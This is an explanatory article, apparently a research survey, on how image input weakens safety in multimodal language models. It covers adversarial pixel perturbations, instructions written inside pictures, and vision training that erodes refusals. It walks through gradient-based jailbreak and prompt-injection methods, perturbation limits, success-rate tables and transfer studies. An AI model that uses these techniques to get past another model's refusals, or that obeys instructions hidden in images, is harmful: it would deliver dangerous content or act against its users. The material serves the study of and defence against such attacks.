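# Three safety risks of image input in multimodal language models: altered pixels, instructions written in pictures, and safety training weakened by training on images

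## How a language model is given sight, and what its safety training covers

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Research papers also call these models MLLMs (multimodal large language models) or VLMs (vision-language models). A user can, for example, photograph a receipt or a page of homework and type a question about it. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, as they do text-only chatbots, but since 2023 researchers have collected cases in which a picture gets a model to comply.

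Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts*, gathered the early evidence into a survey for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They concluded that image input brings three risks:

1. An attacker can alter a model's behaviour cheaply by making small, computed changes to an image's pixel values. Such a change is an adversarial perturbation, and a person looking at the image will often not notice it.
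2. A model that refuses a harmful instruction in typed form often obeys it when it appears as writing inside a picture. Multimodal models read such writing without a separate tool; the older name for the ability is optical character recognition (OCR).
3. Training a language model on images together with text weakens the safety training it had before.

A model could have any one of these weaknesses without the other two, so each claim needs its own evidence. In 2024 that evidence was narrow. The survey's table of attacks lists fourteen papers, thirteen of them from 2023. Eight of the fourteen tested attacks on the open research model LLaVA or its successor, LLaVA-1.5, and only four included a commercial system (Google's Bard or OpenAI's GPT-4V). In the survey, Liu and colleagues also complained that the attack papers used different test sets and did not compare their methods with one another.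 The three claims therefore apply to the models of 2023, and later measurements are needed to show whether they hold for those of 2025 and 2026.

More recent surveys classify attacks differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) sorts them by the attacker's goal. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the failure occurs in one input channel, in the matching of image to text, or in the combination of the two. These schemes cover more kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, but the 2024 list has the advantage that each of its items can be tested and could turn out to be false.

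### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA is a good example of how a model processes an image, because many attacks used it and its design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (a different team from the survey's) built it by joining two already trained networks, as described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). One was Vicuna, an open chatbot derived from Meta's LLaMA. The other was the vision encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images with their captions.

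A picture of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the encoder as 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The encoder cuts the picture into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the square shows in the context of the rest of the picture.

Vicuna cannot use them as they stand. Its own inputs are vectors of a different length, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), which it looks up in a fixed table. The connector, the trained layer between encoder and language model, has to convert one kind into the other. In LLaVA it is a single matrix multiplication,

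$$H = W \cdot Z$$

where $Z$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is a matrix whose entries come from training, and $H$ is a list of visual vectors, each exactly as long as a word vector. The model puts $H$ before or after the vectors of the typed question and from then on processes the whole row as one sequence. It writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of an answer $x_1, \dots, x_L$ is a product over its tokens:

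$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image, question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

So the image bears on every word of the answer, the first word of a possible refusal included.

The picture is never turned into words along this path, so a filter that scans the typed prompt for dangerous terms cannot check it. Pixels are also easier to optimise than words, partly because a visual vector shifts continuously as the pixels change, while a typed token can only contribute one of the vectors in the table.

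Other models use different connectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the single matrix with a small neural network. MiniGPT-4, another open model of 2023, puts a module called a Q-Former in front of its matrix. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) explains that the Q-Former uses learned query vectors to extract the most meaningful features from the image, and that it passes on far fewer visual vectors than LLaVA does. OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS use cross-attention, in which layers inside the language model draw on the image features during processing.

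### Which parts the training changes

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both started from Vicuna, and both needed a connector. They differ in what happened to Vicuna itself.

The developers trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only the matrix $W$ on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen but trained the language model along with the matrix. This second stage, visual instruction tuning, uses images paired with questions and answers to teach the model to hold a conversation about what it is shown. The chatbot version used 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 pieces of reasoning about a scene. A text-only model, GPT-4 in most cases, wrote them from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. None of the three categories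 is for harmful requests and refusals.

In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) froze the language model (Vicuna), the image encoder and the Q-Former, and trained only a single linear layer on about five million image-caption pairs. This took about ten hours on four graphics processors. The resulting model repeated itself and broke off mid-sentence, so they trained it for another seven minutes on about 3,500 longer, cleaned-up descriptions.

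A question typed to MiniGPT-4 without a picture goes to the original Vicuna, while LLaVA always uses a Vicuna altered by further training. Only the LLaVA design can therefore show damage to the language model's own refusals. Such damage cannot explain why an image gets a harmful answer out of MiniGPT-4, whose language model is frozen.

### Models that learn from images earlier

Both of these designs add vision to a finished chatbot. Developers have since moved away from this approach, though less completely than their vocabulary suggests. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift from "late fusion", in which vision is added afterward, to "early fusion", in which training includes images from the beginning, and gives Gemini, Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 as examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) uses the phrase "natively multimodal". *More Than Seeing*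 (2026) defines native training strictly, as training a single model from scratch on interleaved images and text, with both sharing the same parameters throughout.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model close to that definition. Its developers included images from the first step of training. Multimodal tokens made up 10 per cent of the first stage, 15 per cent of the second and 12.5 per cent of the remaining three, or about 1.7 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in total. That is far more than LLaVA's 595,000 captioned images and 158,000 instruction examples. However, the developers took a pretrained vision encoder from another model, Qwen3-VL, and kept it frozen at first. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) meets the definition fully by using no pretrained encoder. Instead, a single layer maps patches of the image directly to vectors.

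Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, falls between models trained on images from the start and text-only models given vision later. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) has a section on "native multimodal pre-training" and reports that, for a fixed budget of tokens, including a low share of images from early on worked better than adding a high share late. But according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Moonshot built the model from K2-Base, a text-only model, by adding a vision encoder and continuing the pre-training on 15 trillion image and text tokens. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) points out that many models still begin as text-only ones.

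For safety, the order of training probably matters more than the label. Vicuna was already a finished chatbot when LLaVA's image training began, so that training could weaken its refusals. Kimi K2.5 and Youtu-VL 2.0 learned from images while they were still base models, before developers normally teach refusals, so there was no finished safety training to damage. This is an inference from the order of training, not a measurement, and it doesn't show whether the refusals taught afterwards cover pictures.

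Researchers have measured how adding images affects ordinary text ability. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained language models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and varied when they introduced images. With the total amount of data fixed, adding images late made the models worse at predicting text, by about the same amount at every size. When the later training consisted of captioned images alone, text ability collapsed. Keeping text in the training data avoids most of this loss. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose image training was 70 per cent text stayed within a point of a text-only control. However, a model could keep its ability to predict text and still lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

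### What safety training teaches

A language model that has only been pre-trained will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests; papers often call the result alignment. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests answered with refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge alternative answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer more often.

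Safety training changes the model's weights rather than adding a list of forbidden subjects. A refusal becomes the likely continuation when the vectors inside the network resemble those that harmful requests produced during training. If all of those requests were typed, refusal depends on resemblance to typed text. A visual vector has the same number of dimensions as a word vector, but nothing in the connector's training requires a picture of a dangerous thing to produce vectors close to those for the words that name it. Caption data rewards correct descriptions, but not treating the content as a reason to refuse.

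That argument explains why refusals need not carry over, but sometimes they do. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026), which proposes a defence, examined how the two outcomes differ. It used keywords from six categories of risk to construct an "unsafe" region in the language model's vector space, then measured at each layer how closely the visual vectors of harmful test images pointed towards that region. The similarity was consistently lower when the model complied than when it refused. This fits the argument well, but it is a correlation, and pictures that get past a model may also differ in other ways from pictures that do not.

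Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. *Text2VLM* (2025) took harmful requests from text-only tests and moved the key words into a picture. Every model tested refused less often, even when it had understood the task. The models were all open ones, and some were poor at reading the pictures.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) offers indirect support. It compared text-only models with versions of them that had received vision training, on problems that can be posed in words or as an image. The vision training taught the models to use visual vectors when these were present, but did not make them meaningfully better at the same problems in text. The study tested transfer in the opposite direction, from images to text, and measured skill rather than refusal. Still, its result makes it less safe to assume that whatever a model learns through one channel is available in the other.

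The obvious remedy is to include pictures in the safety training. In 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build a good safety dataset for visual instruction tuning, or what difficulties would arise in using RLHF with images. In 2026, Jain and colleagues still described safety alignment as "commonly strongest for text".

### Who attacks, and with what access

There are two kinds of attack with images. In a **jailbreak**, the user is the attacker and chooses a picture to get something the model should refuse. In a **prompt injection**, the user is honest, but a third party has planted instructions in material the model will process for the user, such as an image on a web page. The attacker is the user in ten of the fourteen attack papers in the 2024 survey and a third party in three, while the remaining paper covers both cases.

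Safety training defends against jailbreaks but not against injected instructions. A jailbreak is a request for content that the model has been trained to refuse, at least when the request is typed. An injected instruction may look harmless. In one attack that Jain and colleagues review, an altered image made a model call a calendar tool when the user had not asked it to. A model has no reason to refuse to open a calendar, and the problem is that the instruction didn't come from the user.

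Papers use these terms differently. Liu and colleagues use "visual prompt injection" for any harmful text placed in an image, even when the user puts it there. Most of their examples are jailbreaks by the definition above.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With **white-box** access, they have the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output, so success rates under this condition are best treated as a worst case. With **black-box** access, they can only send queries and see the answers, as is the case for anyone attacking a commercial service. They may then try an image they prepared on another model, hoping it transfers to the target. **Grey-box** access is partial. It is realistic for image attacks because a model whose own weights are secret may contain a vision encoder that anyone can download. Of 65 works that Jain and colleagues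 tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box, and 9 a mix.

Studies usually measure these risks by the **attack success rate**, the share of test cases in which the model gives the harmful output. If 30 of 100 attempts produce it, the rate is 30 per cent. Some studies have people read the answers, some search the answers for set phrases, and some use another language model to judge them, so rates from different papers may not be comparable. The rate without the attack also matters. If the same model already complies with 20 of the 100 requests when they are typed without a picture, the picture has added ten percentage points.

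## Small pixel changes and why images are cheaper to attack than text

Before multimodal models, researchers had studied adversarial perturbations for about a decade on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. They had found that a barely visible change could push a picture into almost any category the attacker chose. Multimodal models have inherited this weakness. Jain and colleagues point out that developers often reuse vision encoders trained on images alone, and that an alteration designed to fool a classifier can fool such an encoder too. An attacker has more to gain from fooling a multimodal model, because it writes free text and sometimes operates other software, while a classifier can only return a wrong label.

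### How small a small change is

Let $x$ be the list of colour values in a picture and $x'$ the same list after the attack. The usual limit on the change is

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest difference between the two pictures at any single colour value. The limit therefore restricts how much each value can change but not how many can change, and an attacker will normally change nearly all of them.

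Researchers write $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the colour range. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 16/255$ lets every value move by up to 16 steps in either direction, about 6 per cent of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, it can only be 119, 120 or 121. Some papers instead use the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which measures the total alteration.

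Researchers disagree about how large a pixel change can be before a person would notice it. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) allows changes of 16/256 and calls this "a common imperceptibility standard". Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe 16/255 as large. They used only 1/255 and 4/255 because they were studying attacks on honest users, which work only if the user doesn't notice the change.

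A user who is trying to jailbreak a model doesn't need to hide the changes and can upload a picture that looks like static. Some of the best-known results in this field come from experiments that set no limit on how much an image could be changed. These images do not fit well with the definition in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which describes an adversarial image as a clean one with changes that humans find difficult to perceive. The evidence that such attacks take little effort often comes from different experiments than the evidence that people cannot see them.

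### Why pixels are easier to search than words

To build an adversarial image, the attacker chooses an output and defines a loss, a number that falls as the model gives that output a higher probability. In a model like LLaVA, every step from the pixels to that probability is smooth arithmetic, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one number $g_i$ for each colour value in the image, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all 150,528 numbers for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

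For a small change $\delta$ the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the largest fall under this formula is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each term may be tiny, but there are 150,528 of them, and the attacker can choose the sign of each $\delta_i$ so that they all add to the fall. Shifts of a few colour steps can therefore together change the model's answer. The approximation holds only near the starting picture, so in practice the attacker makes a small change, computes a new gradient and repeats.

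Each pixel has only 256 levels per colour, so its values are not continuous, but the levels are close enough together that this hardly matters. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) rounded their finished attack images to whole colour levels before testing them, and most still worked.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. A typed text's vectors also have a gradient, but a small step along it leads to a vector that matches no token in the model's table. The attacker has to replace one token with another. The formula above is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change, so the attacker has to run the model again to learn whether a swap helped. A text of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 320,000 single swaps, and the attacker has to search again after each accepted swap. The best text attacks use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then test them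 by running the model.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible pictures and texts. In MiniGPT-4, a picture takes up as much room in the language model's input as 32 text tokens. Its colour values allow $256^{150528}$ pictures, or about $10^{362507}$, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow $10^{128}$ texts.

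The numbers are correct, but they do not explain why image attacks are easy. The search takes little compute because the gradient gives the attacker a direction at every step. Nobody could try out $10^{128}$ texts either, and having more candidates does not make a working one easier to find. The limit $\varepsilon = 1/255$ still leaves up to $3^{150528}$ versions of a given picture, about $10^{71820}$, yet three of the four attacks that Bailey and colleagues tried never succeeded within it.

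Input size seems to affect how much an attacker can control once the search is feasible. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compared attacks on typed tokens with attacks on activations, the vectors inside a language model. The attacks on activations were much stronger, but per bit of input, both gave the attacker control over a similar amount of output. Fort takes this as evidence that adversarial attacks arise from a mismatch between the number of input and output dimensions. If so, a picture gives an attacker a lot of control partly because it contains much more adjustable information than a sentence. However, Fort changed activations directly, while a picture can only produce activations that the encoder and connector allow.

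### One image, many requests

Qi and colleagues tested whether a single image could weaken a model's refusals in general. They took a few dozen derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole, and computed an image that made MiniGPT-4 more likely to write them. Then they paired the image with requests unrelated to those sentences.

The main test used 40 harmful instructions in four categories. The researchers drew ten answers to each and read them all to see whether the model had complied. A second, automated test gave the model 1,225 openings of texts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and a classifier counted the answers that were toxic in at least one of six ways. The results for MiniGPT-4, in per cent, were:

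| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Altered, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Altered, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Altered, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 |
| Altered, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
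| Adversarial text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 |

Later papers tend to cite the rise in identity attacks from 26.2 to 78.5 per cent and the rise in toxic continuations from 34.8 to 67.2 per cent. The first result comes from an image whose pixels could be changed without limit, and the second from one with $\varepsilon = 64/255$, which allows changes of up to a quarter of the colour range. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, the figures are 61.5 and 53.6 per cent, both well above the baselines.

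The column on violence and crime is the most informative, because compliance rose by 30 to 37 percentage points even though none of the sentences used to create the image dealt with crime. Qi and colleagues compare the effect to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a language model to a new task by adjusting only its input. On this view, a few examples of harmful text are enough to make the model generally harmful.

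However, MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because it complied with about half of the requests concerning disinformation or violence even when shown an ordinary picture. The adversarial image weakened refusals that were already inconsistent. Some columns are also based on less evidence than others. The percentages fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions, in which case the column on hostility to humanity covers only three requests.

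Results from a better-defended model answer part of this objection. Qi and colleagues repeated the automated test on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF to refuse harmful requests. Toxic continuations rose from 9.2 to 52.3 per cent, a bigger increase than MiniGPT-4's, though 52.3 is the highest result from four strengths of attack. Images made for one model also had some effect on the others, though usually less. The main evidence for LLaVA is that it continued offensive text, which is a milder failure than giving someone instructions for a crime.

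For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran a text attack on MiniGPT-4 with the same objective and the same 32-token limit. It took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was less effective overall. It halved the model's rate of compliance with requests about violence and crime instead of raising it. However, it did better than the image with the tightest limit on pixel changes at producing disinformation, and about as well on toxic continuations and identity attacks. The researchers cautioned that no theory guarantees the advantage of images and that better methods of searching text might narrow the gap.

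### When text attacks failed

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, published at almost the same time, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) reported a starker version of the same contrast. Their image attacks on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two variants of MiniGPT-4 all succeeded. LLaVA needed the smallest change, with a mean $\ell_2$ distance of 0.86 from the starting image, against 2.51 and 2.71 for the MiniGPT-4 variants and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, although these averages differ by a factor of only three to five. They could not explain the difference and attributed it to implementation details.

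The 100 per cent success rate means that every attack produced an answer containing a toxic phrase the attacker had chosen in advance, which a simple text search can check. This shows precise control over what the model writes, but not that the model would give competent help with something dangerous. When the researchers asked an attacked model for advice on a serious crime, they judged its answer to be rather poor. The starting images were random noise, not photographs.

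The same team also tried two existing attacks that use text alone, letting each change up to 30 tokens. The better attack succeeded in up to 84 per cent of cases on GPT-2, an old model without any safety training, but in at most 8 per cent on Vicuna, the chatbot inside LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

To check whether Vicuna's training had protected it against hostile text or the attacks were just too weak, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on cases where they knew a solution existed. They searched huge numbers of short texts by brute force until they found some that made GPT-2 produce a particular, very unlikely next word. Then they ran the two attacks to find any text with the same effect. The better one solved 11.1 per cent of these cases and the other 3.1 per cent. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, the better one solved only 30.6 per cent.

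The text attacks therefore missed existing solutions, and their failure on Vicuna was no evidence that Vicuna was safe. The image results also gave reason to doubt its safety, because they proved that some input vectors make a safety-trained model produce harmful output. They did not show whether any sequence of real words has the same effect, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would find such sequences.

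### Changes an honest user would miss

A third party who alters a picture for an honest user to pass on must keep the change invisible, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small, which isn't necessary for a jailbreak.

Schlarmann and Hein tested OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters. Some of their alterations were meant only to make the model's answers worse. Changing pixel values by at most 1/255, a single colour step, cut accuracy on one set of questions about pictures from 34.7 to 1.9 per cent. With a limit of 4/255, the model's captions scored worse on a standard measure than captions randomly assigned to the wrong pictures.

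Getting the model to write a particular sentence was harder, and success depended on the sentence. A short message asking the user to reset a password appeared in full for 52 per cent of pictures at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. A longer false statement about vaccination appeared in full for 4 per cent at 1/255 and 84 per cent at 4/255. In a trial on 100 pictures at 1/255, using ten times as much computation raised success from 56 to 83 per cent. Schlarmann and Hein lacked the computing power to do this in their main tests, so those figures probably understate what an attacker with more of it could do.

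Bailey and colleagues set themselves a more difficult goal. Their images had to work whatever the user typed alongside them, and they tested them on instructions the attack had not seen. The target was LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat. They tried four outcomes: making the model output a text of the attacker's choice, making it pass the user's message to an outsider through a software command, getting it to comply with harmful requests, and making it treat a false fact as true. They reported these success rates, in per cent:

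| Limit on the change | Chosen text | Leaked message | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| ε = 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| ε = 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| ε = 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| ε = 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| ε = 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |

For the first three outcomes, the attacks almost always failed at 2/255 but mostly worked at 4/255. Schlarmann and Hein had some success at 1/255, probably because they computed a separate alteration for each picture and did not need it to work for every possible question, though the two teams also used different models.

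Planting a false fact was much harder. *Image Hijacks* states in its summary that all four attacks succeed more than 80 per cent of the time and require only small changes, but the false-fact attack did not do both. It succeeded 10 per cent of the time when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, and passed 80 per cent only when the researchers removed the limit. This attack is also the subtlest of the four, because the model has to answer related questions consistently with the falsehood. Small changes seem to be enough to force a fixed output but not to make the model answer as if a false fact were true.

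### How low the cost is

According to the 2024 survey, perturbations bring "satisfying attack results with low cost". "Low cost" could mean that the attack needs few resources, or that it needs fewer than alternatives such as attacking text. In 2023 the evidence seemed to support both, but the comparison with text did not hold for long.

In July 2023, weeks after the conjecture, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published a text attack that worked reliably, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Carlini and Nasr were co-authors. The attack elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, the model on which earlier attacks had peaked at 8 per cent (by a different measure of success). Its components already existed, and most of the gain came from combining them well and considering swaps at every position in the text at each step. In a stricter test,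 which required the model to reproduce an exact string, the new method succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an older method called AutoPrompt. Qi and colleagues had used AutoPrompt for their text attack, so their factor of 12 compares images with a text method that was about to become obsolete.

Later comparisons use the stronger text attack, and the gap is narrower. Bailey and colleagues gave it as many tokens as LLaVA uses for an image. It succeeded on 82 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 92 per cent for their best images and only 64 per cent for the image with no limit on pixel changes. Images kept a large lead on exact outputs. The text attack produced the chosen sentence 13.5 per cent of the time and never leaked a message correctly. Many of its failures on the chosen sentence were near misses, with the right words followed by a few wrong ones.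 In this experiment, images were therefore better mainly at producing exact outputs, which matter more to a third party who wants a working web address or software command than to a jailbreaker.

Meta's Chameleon converts each picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as language models do with words. The conversion makes discrete choices, so no gradient passes through it, and image attacks lose their natural advantage over text attacks. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a smooth substitute for the conversion step and used it to compute attack images. These succeeded on 71 per cent of 80 harmful requests, compared with 64 per cent for text attacks, and took about a third of the computation.

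However, those image figures come from runs with the substitute still in place. When the researchers sent the images through Chameleon's real conversion step, one version of the attack fell to 47.5 per cent and the other to zero. The text attack was therefore more successful on the model as people would actually use it. This supports the gradient explanation, because most of the advantage of attacking images disappears without a smooth path from pixel to output. It also means that how easy images are to attack depends on a design choice that LLaVA and many of its successors share, but not all models do.

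An attacker who has the weights needs modest computing resources. Bailey and colleagues spent at most 12 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor to make an image that caused a model to produce a chosen text. Attacking only the vision encoder can be much faster. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an encoder-only attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from 2025, took about 100 seconds. Running the attack through the whole model could take more than 20 minutes and still fail. That attack makes a model misdescribe a picture, a lesser goal than breaking its refusals.

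Attacks are harder without access to the model's weights. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) repeated the experiment of Qi and colleagues without gradients, using the model's responses to trial images to estimate how to change the pixels. With no limit on the size of the change, the results on MiniGPT-4 were within four percentage points of the original ones in all four categories, but they were worse under tight limits. The search took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP, 19.4 for LLaVA and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4. These are small open models from 2023 that the researchers could query as often as they liked, whereas the operator of a commercial service could notice and block a long series of nearly identical images.

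Jailbreaking a model with an altered image is easiest for someone who has the model's weights, but that person often doesn't need an image. Rando and colleagues also tried suppressing Chameleon's refusals directly by editing its internal activations. This worked on 81 per cent of new requests, compared with 73 per cent for their best all-purpose image and 50 per cent for text.

It adds more when the person who computes the image does not run the model. Many companies build public services on open models, and an attacker can download the same weights, prepare an image and use it on the service. Qi and colleagues note that such an image can also circulate online. The people who then upload it don't need the weights or the expertise required to compute it.

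## Whether altered images work on models an attacker cannot inspect

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their models' weights secret. An attacker could search for an effective image by trial and error, but this is slow and may alert the operator. The alternative, called transfer, is to compute the image on an open model and use it on the closed one.

The risk that altered pixels pose to commercial models depends largely on how well images made to attack one model work on others. If they transfer well, an attacker can develop images on an open model and use them against closed ones, so keeping weights secret gives little protection. Otherwise, the threat is mainly to people who run open models. In 2023, precedents suggested that the images would transfer well, since altered pictures that fool one image classifier often fool others, and Zou and colleagues had used open models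 to compute attack texts that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

### More than forty open models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreak images would follow these precedents and transfer between models. They used more than 40 open multimodal models, including 18 they built themselves. Most came from Prismatic, a suite whose models combine different vision encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could test whether sharing a component helped an image transfer.

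An attack counted as successful only if the answers were both harmful and of practical use to someone with a harmful goal. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, scored the answers on this standard. The researchers computed each image from pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, then tested it on requests not used to compute it.

They began by attacking 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for, and finding one took about as long whether or not the language model had been safety-trained. The images had almost no effect on other models, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, or when the attack started from a photograph instead of random noise.

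The usual remedy is to compute one image against several models, so that it depends less on any one model's peculiarities. Bailey and colleagues had tried this with two models and failed. Schaeffer and colleagues formed three groups of eight models and computed one image per group. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that the extra models barely restricted the search. The researchers conjecture that this is because a picture can take vastly more forms than a short text, so the search can find one that exploits a separate weakness in each of the eight models without exploiting any weakness they share with a ninth. This explanation fits the results for the groups.

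### Exceptions among near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easiest, among four models with the same encoder, language model and starting values in the connector. One model was trained on a single set of visual instruction data, and the others on that set plus one or two more. An image computed on the first model raised the score for harmful and useful answers on the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The score on the first model itself was about 87.5 per cent.

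Further training made the attack much less effective. The researchers attacked a model after one pass through its training data, then tried the resulting image on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score was about 40 per cent, not far above the roughly 30 per cent without any attack.

The two models in another pair also started from identical parts, but one had its connector and language model trained together from the beginning, while the other had its connector trained alone first. An image made for the first had no effect on the second. Even an image computed on eight close relatives of the second model failed, although for the other targets, eight close relatives were enough to bring the score near its maximum.

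These exceptions are of little use to someone attacking a commercial model, because outsiders don't normally have eight near-copies of it. They matter more for companies that adapt an open model, because the original is public.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images are impossible. They tested only open models and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. But the Prismatic models had received no safety training after gaining vision, so good defences cannot explain why the images failed on them.

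### Why text transfers better than pictures

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study with some of the same researchers, proposes an explanation based on the difference between changing a model's input and changing the vectors inside it. Two models with similar training tend to give similar outputs for the same input, so an input that is harmful for one is often harmful for the other. But they may store the same information in different internal coordinates, in which case the same change to their vectors has a different effect in each model.

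In a simplified model, a network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ entries and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. A second network computes the same function, but its internal coordinates are rotated by a matrix $Q$. Any change to $x$ changes both outputs by the same amount. If an attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to each network's internal vector, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

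For the most damaging $\delta$ of a given length, which points in the direction of $w$, the ratio of the second change to the first is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If the rotation is random, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 entries, a common width for the language models in these experiments, that comes to about 1.2 per cent. Almost none of the attack survives the move to the second network.

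Gupta and colleagues argue that in models like LLaVA the language model's real input is text, and that a picture acts more like a direct change to that model's internal vectors. They are replying to the objection that a picture is an input and so, on this theory, should transfer perfectly. Each connector translates pictures in its own way, so the same pixels push two language models in unrelated directions.

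Their experiments partly support this reply. On 100 test pictures, no pair of models they compared had similar vectors just after the connector, although models with the same language model had similar vectors again in the last layer. When the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and computed changes directly to the vectors that enter the language model, those changes transferred. Text attacks on 16 Prismatic models also transferred. Texts computed on two models worked up to 100 per cent of the time on some of the other 14, but failed completely on others.

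This points to the connector as the obstacle, which agrees with the earlier failure to transfer between models whose connectors were trained differently. However, the experiment changed vectors rather than pictures, and it does not establish that any real picture could produce the vectors that transferred. The study also covers only models with a separate encoder and connector. Rando and colleagues found no transfer between versions of Chameleon, which has a different design, and Gupta and colleagues can only suggest that those versions also represent images differently.

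This obstacle may be temporary. Some researchers argue that the internal representations of models become more alike as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues point out that if this is right, attacks on those representations could begin to transfer between models.

### More toxic text and more harmful help

A year before the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, Qi and colleagues had reported that their images did transfer. They computed images on each of three models and tried them on the other two. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with the model that the image was made for on the left:

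| Image made for | On MiniGPT-4 | On InstructBLIP | On LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

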